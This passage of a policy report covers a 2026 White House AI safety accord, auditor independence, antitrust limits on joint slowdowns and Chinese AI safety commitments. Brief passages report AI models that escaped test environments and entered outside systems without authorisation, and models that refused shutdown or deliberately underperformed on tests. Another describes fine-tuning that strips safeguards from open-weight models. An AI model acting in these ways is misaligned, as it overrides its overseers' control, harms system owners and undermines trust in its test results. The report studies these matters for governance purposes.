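| Internal checks | A team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find | How often it checks, and whom it reports to |
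| External assessment | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Qualifications, access and rules on conflicts of interest |
| Board oversight | An independent board committee that receives all these reports and ensures that the company fixes problems | Which decisions the committee can block |

Banks organise risk management in much the same way, and an auditor can check most of it from minutes and reports. One duty concerns a result instead: companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. A company can clearly fail this duty, which makes it a better starting point for a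 performance standard than the rest of the accord. Drafters would still have to define "unintended", because an agent may break into a system while following a careless instruction.

The accord mostly covers how a company supervises itself, although officials had discussed more specific rules that summer. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July the government and the companies were negotiating benchmarks and timelines for releasing advanced models, and who would get access to them.

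The accord also states that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures in laws or regulations, though the companies commit to them regardless. For now, it has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described it as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, but one that left questions unanswered.

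The commitments could have some legal effect anyway. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law, can act against companies that deceive customers. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would risk such action. A day after the signing, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the FTC would investigate AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

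### Deadlines for internal standards

The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company promised to have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models |
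| 31 December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A compliance review by a committee of independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) |

The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order is awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor hired that early could help improve the standards, but would then be judging work it had helped write.

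Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards," so they do not establish a common minimum across companies. Suppose one company requires twenty days of outside red teaming before a release and another requires two. Both would meet the January deadline, and an auditor could truthfully report that each follows its own standard. Outsiders have no role in writing the standards, and a company can change them alone, as it can its safety framework. The published deadlines do not require companies to make the standards public.

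The promised meetings could produce one shared text, but it would be an industry code, not a consensus standard. Customers, researchers and the developers that did not sign would have no say, and the process would not meet ANSI's rules on openness and balance. The companies could offer the text to INCITS as a contribution to its frontier AI project. Even six separate internal standards would be useful to that committee if the companies shared them, since its members could see which requirements every company already accepts.

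### Who counts as an independent auditor

In November, Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objected that the accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argued in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. An auditor might assess controls it had helped to design, or accept a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Customers could mistake the auditor's favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

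Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from a rule requiring them. But the objection is sound, because the accord uses the word "independent" without setting a test for it. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and outside review of the auditor's quality. Assessors also need both technical evaluators, who know how models behave, and assurance specialists, who know how to judge controls and evidence.

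Financial auditing offers some ready wording. Since 2002, US law has barred a listed company's auditor from also designing its financial information systems, and the partner in charge must change after five years. The international ethics code for accountants treats an auditor as dangerously dependent on a major client that supplies more than 15% of its fees for two years in a row. A committee could adapt these rules:

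> The auditor shall not have designed, operated or advised on any control it assesses within the past two years, and shall not receive more than 15% of its annual income from the developer.

The income limit would be a problem at first. An evaluation group that earns $10 million a year could accept at most $1.5 million from one developer, and a thorough assessment of a frontier model might cost more. A large accounting firm would easily stay below the limit but may never have tested a model for dangerous abilities. A committee could let such firms hire specialist evaluators, provided the specialists could publish their own findings, or it could allow a higher limit for a few years while the market grows.

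Access matters as much as money. Anthropic has gone further than the accord by working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have "employee-like access" to the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the accord as advocating similar steps across the industry. That reading is generous, because a company could satisfy the accord's wording by having an external auditor read documents for a week.

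### How antitrust law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it in two ways, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains for AI developers.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which requires a plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can respond by showing that the agreement also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs usually lose.

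Courts apply the per se rule to a few kinds of agreement. They treat price-fixing, the division of markets and limits on output as illegal in themselves, so the plaintiff only has to prove that the companies agreed, and a good motive is no defence. An agreement among AI companies to stop developing or releasing models looks, in form, like a limit on output.

Safety arguments have failed even when courts did not label the restraint per se illegal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for buyers, and that a trade association could not ask judges to decide otherwise for its own industry.

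The ruling does not prevent companies from writing safety standards. A company can defend a test that lets customers compare products on the grounds that it improves competition. But developers who agree to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making almost the same argument as the engineers, who said that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. That is possible, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on it.

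### Two safety standards before the Supreme Court

Companies have also misused genuine safety standards against rivals, and two cases set the limits for standards committees.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades when a smaller company, Hydrolevel, introduced a version with a time delay and won over an important customer. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman worked out an inquiry to the society about time-delay devices, which McDonnell & Miller then sent. The society passed the inquiry to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such devices might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen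 showed the reply to customers.

The Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, although the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The volunteers had acted with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably took them to be speaking for the society. The majority reasoned that liability would push standards bodies to police their own committees.

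The same thing could happen with a frontier standard. Suppose a start-up asks whether its cheaper biological test satisfies the standard, and an employee of a large developer drafts the committee's reply. If the answer is no, the start-up may lose customers. A committee should therefore assign such replies to people with no stake in the answer, and record who took part.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a standard that many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the code. An expert panel had approved plastic, but members of the association that publishes the code could overturn that decision at its annual meeting. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote. Group leaders used walkie-talkies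 and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390.

Allied Tube argued that it was trying to influence legislation, which the law generally protects. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two and upheld liability for the sales that the plastic maker lost because of the code itself. A jury had set the damages at $3.8 million before they were tripled. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, so following a standards body's procedures does not by itself protect a company that packs the vote.

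The Court recognised that private standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures keep members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. Independent members and published reasons therefore help to protect a committee in court, as well as improving its standard.

### Whom the 2004 Act and the EU guidelines protect

Congress later reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies through the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to these bodies' standards work, including their use of standards to assess conformity. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting a project can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act covers only bodies whose procedures provide for openness, balance, due process,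 appeals and consensus.

The Act expressly does not protect the companies that take part in setting a standard. If a standard illegally causes $50 million of harm, the standards body might owe $50 million, but a developer that manipulated the vote could owe $150 million. A plaintiff can also collect the whole sum from any one of the liable companies. The Act would not protect the accord's private meetings either, because six companies meeting without balanced representation or an appeals process are not a standards development organisation.

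For joint research, developers can also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which the 2004 law amended. Companies that notify the two agencies of a research venture can receive similar protection. This might cover a project to develop a better test for biological uplift, but it would not cover an agreement about when to sell models.

The EU's main rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a standard will normally raise no concern if it meets four conditions:

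- anyone in the market can take part
- the procedure is transparent
- nobody has to comply with the standard
- access to it is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

A standard that fails one of these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the companies have to assess its effects. Some agreements restrict competition "by object", a category close to the American per se rule. Under the treaty, companies can still defend any agreement by showing that its benefits outweigh the harm, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that competition remains. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

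A case about diesel cars shows which kinds of cooperation between competitors the Commission punishes and which it allows. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

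### Four agreements, from safer to riskier

The examples in the following table are invented, and the last two columns are estimates of how the law would apply.

| Agreement | Example | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test method | Every developer tests jailbreaks with 50 attempts per topic | Rule of reason, low risk | Normally no concern if the process is open and voluntary |
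| Shared minimum safeguard | Every model has a filter for dangerous biology requests | Rule of reason, fairly low risk | Usually acceptable if companies may do more |
| Shared threshold that delays release | No developer releases a model above a set limit until its safeguards pass an outside test | Depends on the design; per se treatment is possible | Needs a careful justification |
| Joint slowdown | Developers leave at least six months between frontier models | Probably illegal per se | Probably a restriction by object |

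A shared test method leaves every company free to decide what to build and sell, and customers learn more about what they are buying. The main danger is that the method will favour its drafters. For example, if half the marks were for monitoring customer accounts, developers of open-weight models would be at a disadvantage because customers run those models on their own computers. That might be justified, since nobody can ban an attacker who has a copy of the model, but the committee should record its reasons and let those developers argue their case. Members should also avoid revealing launch dates or prices when they compare test results.

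**A shared minimum safeguard** affects the product and can raise costs for smaller rivals. A large company might easily absorb the $2 million cost of a filter, but the same sum could be a fifth of a start-up's budget. The companies can reduce this problem by specifying the protection required and letting each developer choose how to provide it. They must also keep the minimum from becoming a maximum. If six developers agreed that one filter was enough and that nobody would advertise a second, they would be doing roughly what the carmakers did. A good clause would state that any developer may exceed the minimum and compete for customers by doing so.

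**A shared threshold that delays release** is the hardest to judge and the main subject of most safety frameworks. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have the best-developed proposal, in which an evaluator tests models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

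The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge, so *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) finds little cause for concern. A contract that obliges them all to pause is much riskier because it limits what they supply. Felstead considers an intermediate arrangement more defensible, with each developer signing a separate contract with the same auditor. Under that arrangement, one company's failed test can still keep another company's product off the market.

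A formal standard could avoid that last problem. Suppose developer A's model fails a safety test in March and the repair takes four months. Under a coordinated pause, developer B might have to hold back a similar model until July. Under a standard, B would run the same test on its own model and could release it in April if the safeguards passed. Each developer would also be free not to adopt the standard. A standard would protect the public less than a pause if A's failure points to a danger that B's test misses, but it would be much easier to defend as a product safety rule. The committee could recover some of that protection by requiring developers to report failures quickly so that others could retest.

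A joint slowdown restricts output directly, regardless of how a particular model performs in tests. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay for an AI service, and a court finds that a three-month delay cost each of them $2 a month in lost quality. The damages would be $60 million, or $180 million after tripling. The features that would make a slowdown work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

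### The request for an exemption

Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in an essay on AI systems that could build their own successors. In June, Felstead wrote that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and an exemption from the usual limits on cooperation between competitors. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

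The most important official response came from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Giving his personal opinion, he argued that the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors. By October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

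A private lawsuit came even sooner. On 21 September, about a week after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need to show more than similar public statements, because companies may lawfully copy each other if each decides alone. Evidence of private meetings followed by matching delays would strengthen their case. Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not help the companies' defence when he told reporters after the accord meeting that developers were "moving together as one".

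The White House's presence at such meetings does not make them lawful. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies for raising prices through joint buying. It held that they would have had no immunity even if federal officials had known of the programme and tacitly approved it. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies, which may make an FTC case over those deadlines unlikely. His role does not prevent state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

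Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted an exemption by early December. The European Commission does not seem to have issued special guidance on AI safety agreements either, so its general guidelines apply.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what the law allows. One wrote that a standards organisation may be able to address safety within current law. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Companies would learn from such a letter which parts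 of a plan worry the government, though it would not stop a private lawsuit.

The agencies have some reason to be clearer. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into new ones in early 2026. According to Felstead, several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI developers. In 2014 the agencies set a good precedent in cybersecurity by announcing that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Within months, they could issue a similar statement about sharing jailbreaks, test methods and incident reports.

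Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a narrower exemption. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when national defence requires them, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not serve the purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The accord does not appear to be such an agreement, but the administration could try to turn part of it into one.

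### Does antitrust law block safety standards?

Most of what a frontier standard would contain needs no antitrust exemption. Engineers from rival companies have written safety standards together for more than a century. AI developers already publish joint technical reports through the Frontier Model Forum, can join the INCITS project and have promised the White House that they will meet. None of this required an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, likewise finds more room for joint safety work than the exemption debate suggests.

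Felstead argues that uncertainty about competition law discourages companies from cooperating even where cooperation would probably be legal, because a company that wins in court may still spend years defending itself. A lawyer might therefore tell engineers not to share the results of a failed biological test with a competitor, even though sharing them could prevent an attack and would probably satisfy the rule of reason. Guidance from the agencies would help most in cases like this.

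Critics suspect that the companies are exaggerating the problem. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion has some basis, because a slowdown would suit whichever company is ahead and antitrust law does not prevent a developer from delaying its own model. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August without asking its rivals. The law also does not stop a company from publishing stricter thresholds, admitting outside evaluators or voting for firm requirements at INCITS, so a developer that cited antitrust as its reason for avoiding any of these would be making an excuse.

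But the request concerns a joint slowdown, and the legal obstacle to that is real. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful competitor, so being willing to pause only if others do is not proof of bad faith. The companies would be more convincing if they asked for something narrower, such as permission to act together only after an independent evaluator had found a specific danger, with public records, a fixed end date and no discussion of prices. Even *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which favours cooperation between AI labs, cautions that such cooperation should not be used to hide practices that harm consumers.

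Legislation would largely remove the conflict. If Congress required every developer to hold back models above a certain threshold, companies that complied would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. In November, Amodei proposed principles for a federal law, including outside audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. The Supreme Court has long protected competitors who jointly lobby for legislation, even when that legislation would reduce competition. The six companies could therefore jointly ask Congress for a slowdown that they probably could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

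## Chinese developers' safety commitments and international standards

No Chinese company signed the White House accord, but Chinese developers have made safety promises since 2024. These promises matter to other countries because the companies release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. *Red Lines* (June 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. China also has its own committee for AI safety standards, TC260, and a vote at ISO equal to that of the United States.

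### Promises made at Seoul and at home

Zhipu, now Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the absence of other Chinese firms a substantial limitation. Signatories promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, but according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Chinese signatories had not kept this promise by 2025.

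In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic pledge organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the main promises: safety teams, rigorous model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. An auditor could easily confirm that a company has a safety team. But the pledge is less demanding than the one made at Seoul, because the list includes no capability threshold and no condition under which a company would withhold a model.

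The alliance's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In July 2025 its president presented an expanded text that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. CAICT planned to follow it with company disclosures and tests, according to Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Its absence may mean little, because the new text seems to have been a plan for further work, and DeepSeek and other companies reportedly disclosed that month how they had carried out the first pledge.

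Thirteen companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT also runs safety assessments, and Chinese companies can register for the 2026 round, according to the newsletter ChinAI. CAICT therefore organises the commitments and tests some of the companies that signed them, roughly as if NIST ran the Frontier Model Forum. This makes it easier to turn commitments into tests, but a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register.

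### What the companies do in practice

As of early December 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear to have published frameworks with their own thresholds. Z.AI has come closest. In November, it and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which advises any developer of open-weight models near the frontier on how to assess a release. The guidance does not commit Z.AI to anything about its next model.

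Z.AI had already used a similar approach that August with its GLM-5.3 model. Citing dual-use risks, it let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a practical example of staged release, but they don't say what test result would have kept the weights private.

Less is known about the other Chinese developers. SCSP, an American think tank, writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in October that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence by its Kimi models and that ByteDance had a new safety department. These steps are useful, but outsiders cannot compare them with a written policy.

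Several people told the Asia Society that US chip restrictions can make safety worse by leaving Chinese labs less computing power for tests. This argument serves the interests of companies that want the restrictions lifted, but thorough elicitation does use computing power that a lab could use for training. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If that is right, they would probably follow a standard only if their regulator adopted it.

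Most of the published test results come from outside the companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested frontier models in seven risk areas for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None reached the early-warning level for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most reached it for persuasion. These results predate Concordia AI's August 2026 report that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

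### Red lines, yellow lines and Meta's threshold

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching one. The idea goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed the yellow line as a complement to policies like Anthropic's. Green-zone models need only standard measures, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and authorisation, and red-zone models call for measures such as suspending release.

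The biological threshold differs in structure from the one in Meta's 2025 framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Meta has since replaced that framework.

| Question | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the top threshold? | A red line for biological threats | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
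| What lies below it? | A yellow line that gives early warning | High and moderate levels, defined by uplift |
| What counts besides ability? | Where people use the model, who might misuse it, and how well society can cope | Whether the harm depends on this model in particular |
| What follows at the top? | The developer suspends release and reassesses | The developer stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |

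Tse and colleagues judge whether an open-weight model has crossed a threshold by considering the deployment environment, the sources of threat, the model's enabling capability and society's resilience. The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger a society can absorb.

Suppose a model can help a professional team design a dangerous DNA sequence. The model could stay below the threshold in a country where DNA manufacturers must screen every order, because the team may be unable to get the material, but exceed it in a country without screening. Under Meta's wording, the model's classification would depend on whether the team could have carried out the attack without it. This allows risk creep, since a competitor's release of a similar model could take Meta's out of the critical category.

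The Chinese approach better describes what determines actual harm. But people in every country can download open weights, so a developer releasing them would have to assume the weakest defences of any country, and screening in its own country would count for little.

Neither version is ready for use in a standard. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, with no separate test for each, so two careful assessors could follow the guidance and still disagree. Meta's "uniquely enable" criterion is narrower but equally hard to test, and it could exclude a model that made an existing kind of attack ten times as likely to succeed. A committee could still combine the two structures, since both define levels and attach decisions to them, but it would have to supply the trial, the baseline and the pass mark itself.

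### How TC260 turns guidance into standards

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version as a "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) believes the second version could preview China's technical standards and possibly its regulations.

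TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers some of the risks in American frameworks. It makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. It describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse in tests, or escaped a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last description closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

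Much of the framework deals with other subjects, including false output, bias, personal data, robots and illegal content. It also assigns risk levels partly by how widely people use a system. That makes sense for a faulty medical chatbot, which does more harm the more people use it, but it works badly for weapons risks, because a model with only a thousand users is still dangerous if one of them is planning an attack.

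Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. The officials and researchers behind version 3.0 want to combine company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) on 央广网, China National Radio's website. The White House accord has nothing like these spot checks. But regulators have more discretion when they check a company against flexible guidance than against fixed requirements.

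The state and industry draft standards documents together. A January 2026 draft guide on AI applications, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), names 22 organisations as drafters. Six are technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant. The other 16, or 73%, are government centres, public research bodies and two state-owned banks. If these 16 counted as one interest category, the group would fail both of ANSI's balance tests. The closeness extends to public debate. The CAC's website carried a commentary in which a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher called version 2.0 of the framework a "major leap", as China Daily reported. A standard written this way can progress quickly and the regulator will probably use it, but independent critics have little formal power to delay it.

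TC260 has already turned one AI guidance document into a national standard. It published security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them followed in April 2025. The 2024 text contains the kind of pass marks that frontier frameworks lack. At least 90% of a model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

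The government could set those figures because it already knew which content it wanted to keep out, much of it political. The same figures would not work well for biological weapons. A model that answered 15 out of 300 forbidden questions would pass with a refusal rate of exactly 95%, but 15 detailed answers about making a pathogen could be very dangerous.

National standards on severe risks are at an earlier stage. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that plans for technical standards early that year included frontier risks. However, the later guidelines for AI emergency response mentioned them only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. Work on AI agents is moving faster. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards for agent security, six of them for the next year or two. The report mostly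 addresses data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, but it also suggests limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These could become China's first detailed requirements for controlling AI, even if their drafters see them as ordinary security measures.

### China's path through ISO, IEC and ITU

China already has a working-group leader on SC 42, and its government's policy is to promote Chinese work abroad. The national guide to AI standards, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for the "internationalization" of standards. It set a target for China to take part in at least 20 international standards by 2026 and to write at least 50 national and industry ones. Sending one expert to comment on a draft could count as taking part, so China could meet the international target without gaining much influence. There is no public sign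 of a Chinese proposal on frontier risk at SC 42 or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

China could not impose or veto a standard at SC 42 on its own. If all 49 participating members voted on a proposal, defeating it would take 17 votes, so either China or the United States would need 16 allies to block it. ISO's consensus rule gives a large country more influence than its single vote. A text that either country strongly resisted might pass, but that country's developers would probably not use it.

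Adoption within China is also voluntary. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024, which is an encouraging sign for other process standards but weak evidence that China would accept a common limit.

Chinese developers could also work through ITU, which companies can join and submit proposals to directly. Chinese telecommunications firms have long been active there, and a Chinese developer might get a text on model testing approved sooner at ITU than at ISO. But American frontier developers do much of their standards work elsewhere, and a recommendation they had no part in would probably change little outside the countries that supported it.

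### Clauses that fail when the weights are public

Open weights are the biggest technical obstacle to a common standard, because many safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. The general framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI relies on three such safeguards for models in the yellow zone: checking who uses the model, filtering its inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a developer loses all three when it publishes the weights.

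The remaining safeguards are mostly those trained into the model, and others can undo them. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Researchers have needed as few as ten unrelated training examples to defeat methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data is harder to undo because it leaves less for an attacker to recover, but the attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

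Not every attacker needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can strip them from a large open model and upload the result for ordinary users to download. A standard that assumed only novices would misuse an open model would therefore still have to assume that they had access to the stripped version.

This affects the biological test described earlier, in which a model had to raise novices' success by less than 7 points. Suppose testers are confident that a version without refusals raises success by no more than 5 points, but that a version given further training on virology papers could raise it by 9. A company that keeps its weights and blocks such training would be below the threshold, while a company that publishes the same model would not. The two companies could still follow the same clause:

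> Before release, the developer shall test the most capable version of the model that users could create under the planned form of access and record the modifications tested.

The committee would need an annex listing the modifications and how much computing power testers should use for them, since "most capable" is otherwise a matter of opinion. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025, when it trained its own open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the worst case. A rule with precedents on both sides should be easier to negotiate than one aimed at open weights, which Chinese companies would reasonably see as directed against them.

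Other clauses are harder to apply to models whose weights are published. A developer can't fulfill a promise to withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies, and a deadline for fixing jailbreaks does little if nobody has to install the fix. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision called for stronger protection of some models' weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. For a company that plans to publish its weights, that protection would help only until publication. A standard could require websites that host models to take some precautions, such as removing versions with stripped safeguards, but copies would remain on other sites and in private hands.

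Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest checks for open models that surpass the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below them. This avoids burdening models that add nothing new, but it is risky when closed models have safeguards. Suppose closed models become able to help novices with biological weapons in January, and an open model reaches the same level in October, when the best closed models are well ahead. The open model would qualify for lighter checks, although it could be the first to offer that help without a filter. The guidance does warn that small increases can add up across releases, and a fixed baseline would help with that problem too.

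Open weights also have safety benefits, because defenders can run a model on their own systems and outsiders can check a developer's claims directly. A standard that ignored these benefits would have little chance of acceptance in China or among many Western researchers. Tse and colleagues argue that the useful question is often which form of release to choose. A standard could support this choice by defining stages, such as access for vetted testers, controlled downloads and full publication, and requiring evidence at each one. China seems unlikely to abandon open release soon. Concordia AI judged that even the export controls China proposed in October were "not the end of open weight".

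### What the two countries mean by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. SCSP describes the main tension in China's policy debate as one between political control and rapid adoption, whereas Americans argue more about whether to slow development. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk, the first of which was hostile forces using fake media to stir up public opinion. The Asia Society also found that Chinese regulators focus mainly on content. Chinese researchers who worry about engineered pathogens may therefore agree more with Western researchers on AI safety than with Chinese censors.

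A standard can avoid part of this conflict by defining harm as death, injury or damage to property and infrastructure. That would cover biological weapons and cyberattacks but leave out social stability. Large-scale manipulation would be much harder to define. It is a red-line area in the Shanghai framework and one of the EU Code's four named risks, but a Chinese official could count foreign reporting as manipulation, while a European official could count state propaganda.

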